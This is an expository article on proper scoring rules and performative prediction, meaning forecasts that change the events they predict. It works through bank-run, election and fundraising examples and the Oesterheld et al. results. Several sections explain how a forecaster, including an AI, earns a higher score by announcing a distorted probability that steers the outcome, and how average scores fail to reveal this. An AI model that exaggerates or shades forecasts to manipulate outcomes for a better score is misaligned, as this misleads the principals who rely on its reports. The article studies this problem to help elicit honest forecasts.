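# Scoring rules and honest forecasting when a forecast can change what happens

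## What is a proper scoring rule, and what changes when a forecast affects the event?

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. Meteorologists use scoring rules to compare forecasters, and researchers use them to rank AI systems that predict world events. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters maximize their expected score by stating the probabilities they actually believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. A weather report doesn't change whether it rains, but depositors, investors and doctors often respond to forecasts, and the guarantee fails when their responses affect the event being forecast.

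Suppose a newspaper announces an 80% chance of a run on a bank. Some readers withdraw their money, other customers notice, and the run happens partly because the newspaper predicted it. Something similar happened in 2008 to IndyMac, a $32 billion savings bank in California. On June 26, Senator Charles Schumer wrote to the bank's regulators with concerns about its viability, and the letter became public. Schumer warned in it that large withdrawals by depositors could leave the bank in a disastrous position (KPBS, 2008). In *OTS Closes IndyMac Bank and Transfers Operations to FDIC* (2008), the Office of Thrift Supervision reported that depositors withdrew more than $1.3 billion over the next 11 business days. It named the run as the immediate cause of the closure but acknowledged that the bank was already in distress. Schumer replied that the letter held "no new revelations" and that the regulator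 had been asleep (Associated Press, 2008). How much of the run the letter caused is debatable, and the letter gave no probability. But anyone who pays for forecasts of such events has to consider that the forecasts can affect whether the events happen.

### Paying for honest probabilities

Call the person or AI system that reports probabilities the *forecaster*, and the person who asks for the forecast and sets the score the *principal*. For a yes-or-no event the forecast is a single number p between 0 and 1. A scoring rule S fixes two payments for each p, one if the event happens and one if it does not. If the event's true probability is q, the expected score is the average of the two payments, weighted by their chances:

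S(p,q) = q × S(p, yes) + (1 − q) × S(p, no).

The rule is *proper* if, for every q, no forecast has a higher expected score than p = q. It is *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a lower expected score. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to at least Good in 1952.

The best-known example is the Brier score of 1950, which is minus the squared error. A forecast of p scores −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it does not, so zero is perfect and −1 is the worst possible. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance. A forecast of 70% scores −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it does not, so the expected score is 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. A forecast of 85% scores better if the event happens (−0.0225) but much worse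 if it does not (−0.7225), for an expected score of −0.2325. A forecast of 50% has an expected score of −0.25. The honest forecast of 70% has the highest expected score, and any other forecast lowers it by the square of its distance from 70%.

Plausible rules can fail this test. Suppose the principal pays p if the event happens and 1 − p if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects 0.58 from reporting it honestly and 0.70 from reporting 100%, and so has a reason to exaggerate. A rule that pays 1 if the forecast is on the right side of 50% and nothing otherwise is proper but not strictly proper. The same forecaster expects 0.70 from reporting 70%, 85% or 100%, so the principal cannot tell from the report which of these the forecaster believes.

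The *logarithmic score* is log p if the event happens and log(1 − p) if it does not. With natural logarithms, the forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of −0.611 from reporting 70% and −0.683 from reporting 85%. The rule is harsher than Brier's at the extremes, since a forecast of 100% for an event that fails to happen scores minus infinity. With three or more possible outcomes, the logarithmic score and its rescaled versions are the only strictly proper rules that depend only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, regardless of how the forecaster spread the rest.

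That property suits language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and training rewards the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this criterion splits into one term per token because the logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole text. Engineers usually call the procedure minimising *cross-entropy loss*, which, as *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) points out, is the same as maximising the logarithmic score. The standard way to fit a language model to text therefore applies a strictly proper scoring rule at each token.

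### The convex function behind every proper score

The Brier and logarithmic scores both belong to the family of proper scoring rules. For a fixed forecast p, the formula above is an average with weights q and 1 − q, so the expected score plotted against the true probability q is a straight line. Each possible forecast has its own line. Under a proper rule, no line is higher at q than the line for the forecast q, so the expected score of an honest forecast, written G(q), follows the upper edge of all the lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is always convex, meaning that it never rises above a chord drawn between two of its points.

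The argument also works in reverse. Draw any strictly convex curve G, and pay a forecaster who reports p according to the straight line that touches the curve at p. The line lies below the curve everywhere else. If the true probability is some other q, the forecaster gets the height of the line at q and would have received the greater height of the curve by reporting q. In symbols,

S(p,q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

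where g(p) is the slope of G at p (at a corner of the curve, the slope of any line that touches without crossing). Apart from some technical conditions about infinite scores, the strictly proper rules are exactly those that take this form with a strictly convex G. Choosing a scoring rule thus comes down to choosing a curve, the *generator* of the rule.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the first general characterisation of proper scoring rules, for finitely many outcomes, to the computer scientist John McCarthy in 1956. Leonard Savage used proper scores as a foundation for subjective probability in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery gave the complete version of the characterisation, published in a journal in 2007. McCarthy did not continue working on the subject. In a 1981 letter, he recalled that a colleague had found an error in the 1956 paper, affecting the case with only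 two possible weather outcomes, and admitted that he had never understood exactly what was at issue.

For the Brier score the generator is G(p) = −p(1 − p), with slope 2p − 1. The forecaster who says 85% when the truth is 70% makes a good check. The curve's height at 0.85 is −0.1275 and its slope there is 0.7, so the expected score is −0.1275 + 0.7 × (0.70 − 0.85) = −0.2325, as before. The gap between the curve and the line is the *divergence*, the part of the expected loss that comes from error in the forecast. Under the Brier score it equals (p − q)², and the expected score splits into two pieces:

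S(p,q) = −q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The term −q(1 − q) is what even a perfect forecaster loses because the event is hard to predict. (Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles these figures but doesn't change the best forecast.) For the logarithmic score, G is negative entropy, p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), and the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

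The generator also fixes how much honest forecasters can earn, and the amount depends heavily on the event:

| True probability, honestly reported | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.693 |
| 70% | −0.21 | −0.611 |
| 90% | −0.09 | −0.325 |
| 99% | −0.0099 | −0.056 |

An honest forecast of a near-certain event has a much higher expected score than an honest forecast of a coin flip, even when both forecasters know everything there is to know. No strictly proper rule can give every honest forecast the same expected score, because G would then be flat instead of strictly convex, and the incentive for honesty would be lost. The principal can still choose a rule that scores near-certain "yes" forecasts higher than near-certain "no" forecasts.

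Differences in predictability already complicate comparisons between forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations reflect both the forecaster's performance and how predictable the situations were, so a weather forecaster in a placid climate looks good without any extra skill. ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters on real questions, faces the same problem. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes an adjustment for difficulty that gives less credit for success on easy questions and a smaller penalty for failure on hard ones. In such contests, the predictability of the questions is a matter of luck, which statisticians can correct for. The problem is much more serious when a forecaster can make the event more predictable.

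### Dropping McCarthy's assumption

McCarthy's 1981 letter describes the original problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he reports his actual subjective probabilities. A weatherman cannot influence the weather, and the 1956 paper explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the principal "can influence the predicted event" (quoted in Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). Most later work on scoring has made the same assumption without stating it. The assumption holds when a language model learns from a fixed body of text, because the words it predicts have already been written.

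Much of the classical theory assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. For example, the principal can then add to a proper score any bonus that depends only on the outcome, such as a payment if the bank survives, without weakening the incentive to be honest. The report has no effect on whether the forecaster receives the bonus. If the report can change whether the bank survives, the same bonus gives the forecaster a reason to misreport their belief.

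Researchers call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about, a term they take from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). That paper's main example is a bank that rates a loan applicant as likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A prediction can also defeat itself by making the predicted outcome less likely. The standard example in *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) is a hospital model that flags a patient as likely to be readmitted, which leads staff to arrange extra care that keeps the patient well.

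Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, applied these ideas to probability forecasts and scoring rules. Their analysis centers on a *response function* f. If the forecaster announces p, the event then has probability f(p). In the classical setting f is constant, because the announcement changes nothing. The slope of f measures the *strength of influence*. A slope of 0.25 means that raising the announcement by one percentage point raises the true probability by a quarter of a point. For curved functions, or events with more than two outcomes, the usual measure is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of change in f(p) to change in p. The *inaccuracy* of a forecast is the distance between p and f(p). With more than two outcomes, p and f(p) become lists of probabilities, and the definitions stay the same.

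A *fixed point* is a forecast p with f(p) = p, meaning that it is still accurate after its announcement has affected the event. Oesterheld and colleagues give a stylised example in which a newspaper forecasts a bank run, and announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% are all fixed points. If the newspaper announced 30%, the probability of a run would be only about 25%. A response function can have one fixed point or several, and a discontinuous one may have none.

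Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a forecast can be best. A *performatively optimal* forecast has the highest expected score once its own effect on the event is counted. It maximises S(p, f(p)), where changing the forecast p can also change the event's probability f(p). A *performatively stable* forecast has the highest expected score when the probabilities it has brought about are held fixed. They illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias shifts with the forecast. Suppose, using numbers chosen here for convenience, that the chance of heads is f(p) = 0.525 + 0.25p and that forecasts are scored with the Brier score.

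If the forecaster announces 70%, the chance of heads is 0.525 + 0.175 = 70%. This forecast is a fixed point, with an expected score of −0.21. It is also stable, because no other forecast would score higher on a coin whose chance of heads stayed at 70%. If the forecaster announces 80% instead, the chance of heads rises to 72.5%. The forecast is then wrong by 7.5 percentage points, which lowers the expected score by 0.0056. But a 72.5% coin is easier to predict than a 70% coin, which raises the expected score by 0.0106. The result is −0.205, which is higher than the accurate forecast's −0.21. No other announcement scores higher, so 80% is performatively optimal. It is not stable, because a forecaster who took the 72.5% coin as given would prefer to have announced 72.5%.

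In the general version of the example, the coin has its own bias μ, and the forecast influences it with strength ε. The stable forecast is μ/(1 − ε) above one half, and the optimal forecast is μ/(1 − 2ε) above it (here μ = 0.15 and ε = 0.25). Perdomo and colleagues note that the two coincide only if ε is zero. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also treats them as separate targets, though a stable point approximates an optimal one well under certain assumptions.

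A stable forecast can naturally be understood as the point where repeated correction settles. Suppose a forecaster announces 50% and sees heads come up 65% of the time. The forecaster then announces 65% and sees 68.75%, announces 68.75% and sees 69.7%, and so on towards 70%. The forecaster never considers how the next announcement will affect the coin.

A forecast p is stable if it earns the highest expected score against the probability f(p). Under a strictly proper rule, only the forecast f(p) does so, which means that p is stable exactly when it is a fixed point, p = f(p). Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that a scoring rule can still encourage honest forecasts if something keeps the forecaster from taking its own influence on the event into account. A forecaster who simply maximises the expected score does take it into account.

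### Why a fixed point is the standard of honesty

In the classical setting, an honest forecast is one that matches the forecaster's belief. Once belief depends on the announcement, that definition needs a choice of belief: the one held before speaking or the one held after. Oesterheld and colleagues choose the belief that the forecaster holds given that the forecast has gone out, and so take fixed points as their standard. (In most of their analysis f(p) stands for the belief of a highly capable and knowledgeable forecaster; if the forecaster misjudges its own influence, an honest report can still be mistaken.)

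Their reason is that the principal needs a forecast she can use without knowing f, which they assume only the forecaster knows. A principal who knew the coin's response function could hear "80%" and work out that the chance of heads is now 72.5%. A principal who doesn't know it can draw no useful conclusion, because the true probability might be far above or below the announced figure. If p equals f(p), or comes close, she can take the forecast at face value.

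The newspaper could instead print the chance of a bank run had it published no forecast. For some purposes that number is more useful, but publishing it can change the chance of a run, so it may be badly wrong for depositors deciding what to do after reading it.

A forecast at a fixed point is accurate, but that doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the newspaper example, the 10% and 90% forecasts are equally honest, and the bank's customers would much prefer the 10%. Fybish and Susnjak describe a medical case in which a model predicts that a patient will probably die, clinicians withdraw life-saving treatment in favour of supportive care, and the patient dies. The prediction is then recorded as a success. The hospital readmission forecast is the opposite case, because the predicted readmission never happens, and the purpose of the forecast was to prevent it.

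Oesterheld and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that a highly capable AI forecaster would ideally not consider influencing the world at all or, failing that, would choose good fixed points over bad ones. They still see a use for a forecaster that reliably reports fixed points, good or bad, because a principal could try to consult it only on questions that have just one fixed point and where that point is desirable.

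## Can a public forecast always come true?

A fixed point can serve as a standard of honesty only if one exists, and social scientists doubted that one does long before anyone studied scoring rules for performative forecasts. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the doubt to a 1928 thesis by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory. Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because an authoritative forecast changes what people do and so falsifies itself. Revising the forecast to allow for the public's reaction doesn't obviously help, because the public then reacts to the revised forecast, and so on without end. Morgenstern's illustration was Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train. If Holmes plans to ride to Dover, Moriarty can foresee this and wait for him there, and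 if Holmes therefore plans to get off early, Moriarty can foresee that too.

Forecasts can also make themselves true. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) defined such a prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was the fictional Last National Bank, which was sound until a rumour of insolvency led its depositors to withdraw their money and ruined it. The prophet then cites the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along. Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. The definition of a fixed point is broader than Merton's, since the forecast must be true after publication but need not have been false before.

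In 1954 two papers answered Morgenstern. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which are not published, from public ones, and modelled a commodity market in which suppliers' expectations depend on the published price forecast. Suppose farmers plant more when they expect a higher price, and a forecast of P dollars that they all believe leads to a market price of 90 − 0.5P. A forecast of $80 then produces a price of $50, and a forecast of $50 produces a price of $65. But a forecast of $60 produces a price of $60, so it comes true even though farmers react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani proved that such a forecast exists whenever the price is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast. They concluded that the hard part of social forecasting is making the private forecast, which requires working out what people will do in the first place.

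### Simon's election

In the other paper, Herbert Simon asked whether a pollster can publish a correct election forecast. Some voters may back the candidate they expect to win (a *bandwagon* effect), and others may back the one they expect to lose (an *underdog* effect). Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that each point by which the forecast exceeds 50% moves the result by 0.2 points. With a bandwagon effect, publishing 54% produces 54.8%, so publishing the forecast makes it wrong. Publishing 55% produces 55%, so that forecast comes true. With an underdog effect of the same size, publishing 54% produces 53.2%, and the forecast that comes true is about 53.3%.

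A drawing shows why this works for any continuous reaction. The drawing is a square with the published forecast along the bottom, from 0 to 100%, and the actual vote share up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks the forecasts that come true. If voters ignore the forecast, the result is a horizontal line at 54%, which meets the diagonal at 54%. A bandwagon effect tilts the line up to the right and an underdog effect tilts it down, which moves the crossing point. More complicated reactions bend the line into a curve. At the left edge the curve can't be below the diagonal, because no candidate gets less than 0%, and at the right edge it can't be above the diagonal, because no candidate gets more than 100%. Since the curve has no breaks, it has to touch the diagonal somewhere.

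The same argument applies when the forecast is a probability and the curve is the response function f. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an election in which a near-certain forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. Announcing p changes the favourite's chance of victory from q to a weighted average of one half and q, with weight 4(p − 0.5)² on one half. If q is 90%, announcing 90% lowers the chance to about 64%, while announcing 77.7% lowers it to 77.7%, which matches the forecast.

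With three or more outcomes, a forecast is a list of probabilities, and a curve on paper can no longer show that a fixed point exists. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem can be used instead. It states that a continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set of such lists into itself has at least one fixed point, and the set of all possible forecasts has these properties. The theorem doesn't give the number of fixed points or a method for finding one.

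### When there is only one, and how to find it

A second theorem, due to Banach, guarantees that there is only one fixed point and that repeated correction converges to it, if the strength of influence L is below 1. If there were two fixed points, the response function would leave the distance between them unchanged, but with L below 1 it shrinks every distance. Repeated correction works for the same reason. For the coin with slope 0.25, each correction left a quarter of the previous distance from the fixed point. Perdomo and colleagues proved a version of this for machine-learning models that engineers retrain on the data each deployment produces. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if the population's sensitivity to the model is low enough, relative to how sharply curved and how smooth the loss function is. For a single probability scored by squared error, their condition is also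 that L is below 1.

The newspaper's bank-run forecast shows what can happen above that limit. Oesterheld and colleagues define its response function as

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The slope is 0.4 at the 10% fixed point, 1.225 at the 60% one and 0.64 at the 90% one. If a newspaper keeps correcting its forecast, the forecast drifts down towards 10% if it starts slightly below 60%, and up towards 90% if it starts slightly above. The 60% forecast is as true as the other two, but a newspaper that relied on trial and error would almost never land on it.

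A correct public forecast can exist even when repeated corrections don't converge on it. The philosopher Roger Buck argued in 1963 that a correct public forecast is possible provided the series of corrections settles down. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, called this a tempting mistake about their theorem. If the farmers react three times as strongly, so that the price is 150 − 1.5P, a forecast of $62 produces $57, a forecast of $57 produces $64.50, and the corrections swing ever more widely. A forecast of $60 still comes true, and a forecaster who knows the formula can solve for it directly without entering Morgenstern's regress.

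However, the correct public forecast depends on how far people believe it, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If the farmers in the first example give equal weight to the forecast and to last year's price of $80, the price becomes 70 − 0.25P, and the forecast that comes true falls from $60 to $56. A forecaster who misjudges their trust will publish the wrong number even with a perfect model of the market. In Palacio-Vera's own model, where people revise their expectations after each error, the forecaster sometimes doesn't need to know how many people believe the forecast. If enough people do the opposite of what they expect from others, as drivers do when they avoid a busy road, a correct public forecast is possible without that knowledge, as long as a correct private one is possible. If everyone copies what they expect others to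 do, as in a bank run, the forecaster's main obstacle is credibility.

### Reactions that jump

Continuity is a real restriction. Even Simon's curve is not strictly continuous, because votes come in whole numbers, but in a large electorate the steps are too small to matter. A government that acts once a forecast passes a threshold creates a large step. Boeken and colleagues use the example of a Covid forecast, and *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives a numerical example of this kind. The event has an 80% chance without intervention and a 25% chance with it, and the government intervenes if the forecast is above 50%.

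Take the event to be a large wave of infections and the intervention to be social distancing. Any forecast above 50% triggers distancing and makes the true probability 25%, so the forecast is at least 25 points too high. Any forecast of 50% or less leaves the public unprotected and makes the true probability 80%, so the forecast is at least 30 points too low. In Simon's square, the curve runs along at 80%, well above the diagonal, and drops to 25% at the midpoint without touching it. No number is right, whatever the forecaster knows and however honest the forecaster wants to be. (Boeken and colleagues escape by forecasting the wave separately for each policy. They also note that some real Covid forecasters kept to horizons too short for new policies to have much effect.)

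A forecast given as a single number can lack a fixed point only if the event's probability jumps downward as the forecast rises. An upward jump does not cause this problem. If depositors panic when the forecast of a bank run passes 50%, so that the chance of a run jumps from 10% to 90%, then 10% and 90% are both true forecasts. The problem therefore arises only with self-defeating forecasts, which include many useful warnings.

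Uncertainty about the threshold can restore a fixed point, in a limited sense. In the setting of Oesterheld and colleagues, f(p) is the forecaster's belief, averaged over anything the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose the forecaster thinks the government's threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 45% and 55%. The drop from 80% to 25% then becomes a continuous slope, which crosses the diagonal at about 50.4%. That forecast is an honest report of the forecaster's belief, but someone who knows the actual threshold would still put the chance of a wave at either 80% or 25%. The slope is so steep that announcing 52% instead would lower the believed probability to 41.5%.

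A public forecast can fail for reasons other than thresholds. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. A statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless forecasts are based on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### Being right on average

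A forecaster who can't be right on each occasion might still be right over many. Forecasts are *calibrated* if the event happens on 30% of the occasions when the forecaster says 30%, and likewise for every other figure. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can guarantee calibration in the long run. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) calls this surprising because it holds whatever the outcomes turn out to be. The forecaster needs no theory of the events, and draws each forecast at random, with odds that depend on past errors, so that even an opponent who knows the odds can't arrange for the forecast to be wrong. Under game theory, Holmes should similarly pick the station at random.

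The original guarantee assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the number just drawn. A public forecast breaks this assumption because people see the number and react to it. In the Covid example, a wave follows 80% of the announcements at or below 50% and 25% of those above, so no exact figure can match how often waves follow it. The forecasts can still be calibrated for an audience that rounds them. Suppose the forecaster announces 50.0% on five of eleven occasions, chosen at random, and 50.1% on the other six. Waves then follow half of all the announcements, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated when rounded to the nearest percent. But anyone who keeps the decimal will find that waves follow 80% of the 50.0% forecasts and 25% of the 50.1% forecasts, so neither figure gives them the actual chance of a wave.

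Perdomo's 2025 paper shows that forecasters of this kind exist for any reaction, including one with jumps, and that a computer can find them efficiently without knowing the response function. One suitable algorithm announces a forecast in each round and records the error. Before the next round, it adds up the past errors for each possible forecast, giving more weight to similar cases and similar forecasts. It then chooses a forecast for which the weighted sum is zero, or announces 0 or 100% if there is none. After n rounds, the forecaster stops learning and applies one of the n rules it has used, picked at random for each new case. The remaining miscalibration shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The guarantee can also cover chosen subgroups, such as patients of a certain age, but in the cases Perdomo works out it covers only tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. It also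 needs many rounds in which people react in the same way, which a health service issuing thousands of risk scores has but a government facing its first pandemic lacks.

Calibration is worth having. Foster and Hart show that people who repeatedly choose the best action according to calibrated forecasts have no regret in the long run, meaning that, given the outcomes that occurred, they could not have done better by always responding to a particular forecast with a different action. Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no events scored by squared error, calibrated forecasts are performatively stable if the calibration tests include the rival forecasting rules. This means that no rival rule would have scored better on the same data. Both results take the outcomes as given, so they don't account for the possibility that other forecasts would have produced other outcomes.

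Perdomo's main example illustrates the omission. In it, the event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point below it for higher forecasts, so every forecast is wrong by exactly one point. A forecaster who switches at random between 50% and a figure just above it is calibrated in the rounded sense, but the event still happens about half the time and the average squared error is close to 0.25. No constant forecast does noticeably worse. A forecaster who always announces 0% makes the event happen 1% of the time, and one who always announces 100% makes it happen 99% of the time. Both have an average squared error of 0.01.

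The gap comes from the part of the Brier score that depends on how predictable the event is. Foster and Hart call this part *refinement*. Over a long record of forecasts, it measures how unpredictable the outcomes remain among occasions with the same forecast. Calibration removes only the other part, the error in the forecasts. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer events as well as match them, which is reasonable if low error is the goal. A principal who wants information has less reason to agree, because announcing 0% and announcing 100% give the same low error by bringing about opposite outcomes. Calibration doesn't help in choosing between outcomes either. If a newspaper covers a thousand banks like the one above, announcing 10% for each leads to about a hundred runs and announcing 90% leads to about nine hundred, yet both records are equally well calibrated.

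## Why does the best-scoring forecast usually differ from the truth?

Suppose that exactly one public forecast would come true, people react to forecasts smoothly and mildly, and the forecaster knows how they will react. These assumptions rule out the difficulties in the previous section, but a strictly proper scoring rule will still usually give a different forecast a better expected score.

For example, suppose an analyst publishes the chance that a company will raise the money it needs this year. Investors read the forecast, and each extra percentage point makes success 0.3 points more likely:

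f(p) = 0.7 + 0.3(p − 0.7).

The only fixed point is 70%. The table shows the Brier loss for various announcements, split into error, (p − f(p))², and unpredictability, f(p)(1 − f(p)).

| Forecast | True chance afterwards | Loss from error | Loss from unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 0.0049 | 0.2211 | −0.226 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.2100 | −0.210 |
| 80% | 73% | 0.0049 | 0.1971 | −0.202 |
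| 85% | 74.5% | 0.0110 | 0.1900 | −0.201 |
| 90% | 76% | 0.0196 | 0.1824 | −0.202 |
| 100% | 79% | 0.0441 | 0.1659 | −0.210 |

The best-scoring forecast is 85%, although the analyst knows that the true chance will be only 74.5% if she gives that forecast. Every forecast between 70% and 100% scores better than the honest forecast of 70%, and a forecast of 100% scores the same as the honest one.

As with the biased coin earlier, the analyst gives up some accuracy to make the event easier to predict. In this example, a small exaggeration always gains more in predictability than it loses in accuracy, because the loss grows with the square of the distance from the honest forecast, while the gain grows in proportion to that distance. Announcing 71% instead of 70% loses about 0.00005 in accuracy and gains about 0.0012 in predictability. Each further increase loses more accuracy than the last, until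 at 85% the added loss equals the added gain.

The distortion can be larger. If the company's prospects were better, so that the fixed point was 80% with the same slope, the best forecast would be 100%, although the true chance would be only 86%. The analyst would expect a score of −0.14, compared with −0.16 for an honest forecast. When the fixed point is below 50%, the analyst understates the chance. With a fixed point of 30%, the best forecast is 15%, which lowers the true chance to 25.5%. If the event were a bank run, this false forecast would help depositors by making the run less likely.

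A principal who compares forecasters by their average scores wouldn't catch the exaggeration, because the analyst who says 85% has a better average than an honest colleague. The principal would have to check how often the 85% forecasts come true. After about seventy comparable cases, the gap between 85% and the actual 74.5% could be distinguished from chance, but the analyst would still score better by exaggerating.

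### The forecaster's stake in the event

An analyst who announces 70% scores −0.09 if the company succeeds and −0.49 if it fails. The 0.4 difference gives the analyst a stake in the company's success. This stake does no harm in the classical setting, but here the analyst can raise the chance of success by announcing a higher number.

The Brier score works like a market in shares that pay 1 if the event happens. The price starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.01 for every 0.02 shares the forecaster buys. To forecast 70%, the forecaster buys 0.4 shares at an average price of 0.60, which raises the price to 0.70. The profit is 0.16 if the event happens and −0.24 if it doesn't, which in both cases is the Brier score plus 0.25. A forecaster who can't influence the event, and who thinks it has a 70% chance, buys until the price reaches 0.70.

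A trader with influence has a reason to keep buying. The next few shares cost slightly more than they are worth, but buying them makes the event more likely, which raises the value of the 0.4 shares already bought. At a price of 85%, the trader holds 0.7 shares. Raising the price by another percentage point means buying 0.02 more shares and paying 0.105 too much for each, a loss of 0.0021. It also raises the chance of the event by 0.3 percentage points, which adds 0.0021 to the value of the 0.7 shares. The gain now only equals the loss, so the trader stops buying.

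The same balance holds for any differentiable scoring rule and response function. The expected score of announcing p is

S(p, f(p)) = G(p) + G′(p)(f(p) − p),

where G is the rule's generator and G′(p), its slope, is the forecaster's stake: the payment if the event happens minus the payment if it doesn't. Differentiating with respect to p gives

G′(p) + G″(p)(f(p) − p) + G′(p)(f′(p) − 1).

The two terms in G′(p) alone cancel. At a best forecast strictly between 0 and 100%, the rest must be zero, so

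(p − f(p)) G″(p) = G′(p) f′(p).

The left side is the expected score lost by moving the forecast slightly further from the truth, which depends on the existing error and on how sharply the generator curves. The right side is the expected score gained through influence, which equals the stake times the forecast's effect on the event. For the Brier score, G″ is 2 and G′(p) is 2p − 1, so the condition becomes p − f(p) = (p − 0.5) f′(p). In the analyst's case this is 0.7(p − 0.7) = 0.3(p − 0.5), which gives a best forecast of 85%. With the same response function, the logarithmic score gives about 79.5%. If the condition has no solution between 0 and 100%, as in the example with the 80% fixed point, the best forecast is either 0 or 100%.

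An honest forecast has p = f(p), which makes the left side zero. The right side must then be zero too, so either a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event, or the forecaster gets the same score whether or not the event happens. A strictly convex curve is flat at one point at most, so a given scoring rule gives both outcomes the same score at one forecast at most. Under the Brier score, that forecast is 50%.

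Oesterheld and colleagues prove the corresponding condition for any number of outcomes. With three or more, an honest forecast can also remain optimal if it only shifts probability between outcomes that earn the same score. If a pollster gives three candidates 40%, 40% and 20%, and publication only moves support between the first two, the pollster gains nothing under the Brier score from slightly changing the forecast. With two outcomes, influence can be harmless in this way only if the forecast is exactly 50%.

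The condition also shows whether the best-scoring forecast is too extreme or too cautious. If the forecast tends to fulfil itself, the Brier score rewards a forecast further from 50% than the truth. If it tends to defeat itself, the score rewards a forecast that is too cautious. In the election model of *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. A forecast of 77.7% would match the chance it produces, but the best-scoring forecast is about 70%, which brings more supporters out to vote and raises the favourite's chance to about 83%. The expected score is then −0.156 instead of −0.173. Understating the favourite's chance makes the election easier to predict, as overstating the company's prospects did in the earlier example.

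### Every strictly proper rule fails somewhere

Changing the scoring rule does not, in general, make the best-scoring forecast the same as the stable one. The coin example of Perdomo and colleagues used squared error, but Proposition 1 of Oesterheld and colleagues covers every strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule and any forecast p* strictly between 0 and 100%, there is a response function with strength of influence below 1 for which p* is the only fixed point, yet some other forecast has a higher expected score.

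The proof starts from an extreme case in which announcing any forecast makes it accurate, so that f(p) = p. Announcing 20%, for example, makes the event's chance 20%. The expected score of a forecast p is then G(p). Since G is strictly convex, it can't have its highest point strictly between 0 and 100%, so some other forecast p′ scores higher than p*. For the Brier score with p* at 70%, p′ could be 90%, which scores −0.09 instead of −0.21.

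The next step is to pull every resulting probability slightly back towards p*. If the pull is a fraction α of the distance, the response function becomes

f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp*.

Now p* is the only forecast that comes true, and the strength of influence is 1 − α. The forecast p′ is no longer accurate, but its expected score varies continuously with the event's probability, so a small pull changes that score only slightly. If the pull is small enough, p′ still scores higher than p*.

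For the Brier score, the pull need not be small. When α is 0, announcing 90% scores 0.12 higher than announcing 70%. This advantage shrinks by 0.16α as α grows, so 90% scores higher as long as α is below 0.75. At α = 0.7, the response function is the analyst's, with a slope of 0.3, and 90% still scores −0.202, compared with −0.210 for 70%.

The proposition also covers 50%, where the Brier score gives the forecaster no stake in the outcome. Suppose the fixed point is 50% and the response function has a slope of 0.6. The honest forecast scores −0.25. Announcing 100% makes the true chance 80% and scores −0.20 on average, as does announcing 0%. A tiny change from 50% brings no first-order gain, but a forecaster with enough influence can still improve the expected score with a large change. Under the Brier score, a slope above one half is enough.

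The result is more striking because it is restricted to strengths of influence below 1, which guarantee a single fixed point. The forecaster knows the one forecast that would come true if announced, yet scores better by announcing another. The better score therefore doesn't come from choosing between several self-fulfilling forecasts or exploiting a panic.

### How often honesty is optimal

A proof that every rule fails for some response function leaves open whether such functions are rare. Theorem 2 of Oesterheld and colleagues addresses this by drawing the response function at random. It assumes that the scoring rule is twice differentiable, as the Brier and logarithmic scores are, and that the random functions are smooth, without jumps or kinks. It also assumes that the value f(p) and the slope f′(p) at each forecast have a joint probability density that never exceeds some fixed limit,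 so no exact combination of value and slope has a positive probability. Under these conditions, the probability is zero that any forecast strictly between 0 and 100% is both a fixed point and performatively optimal.

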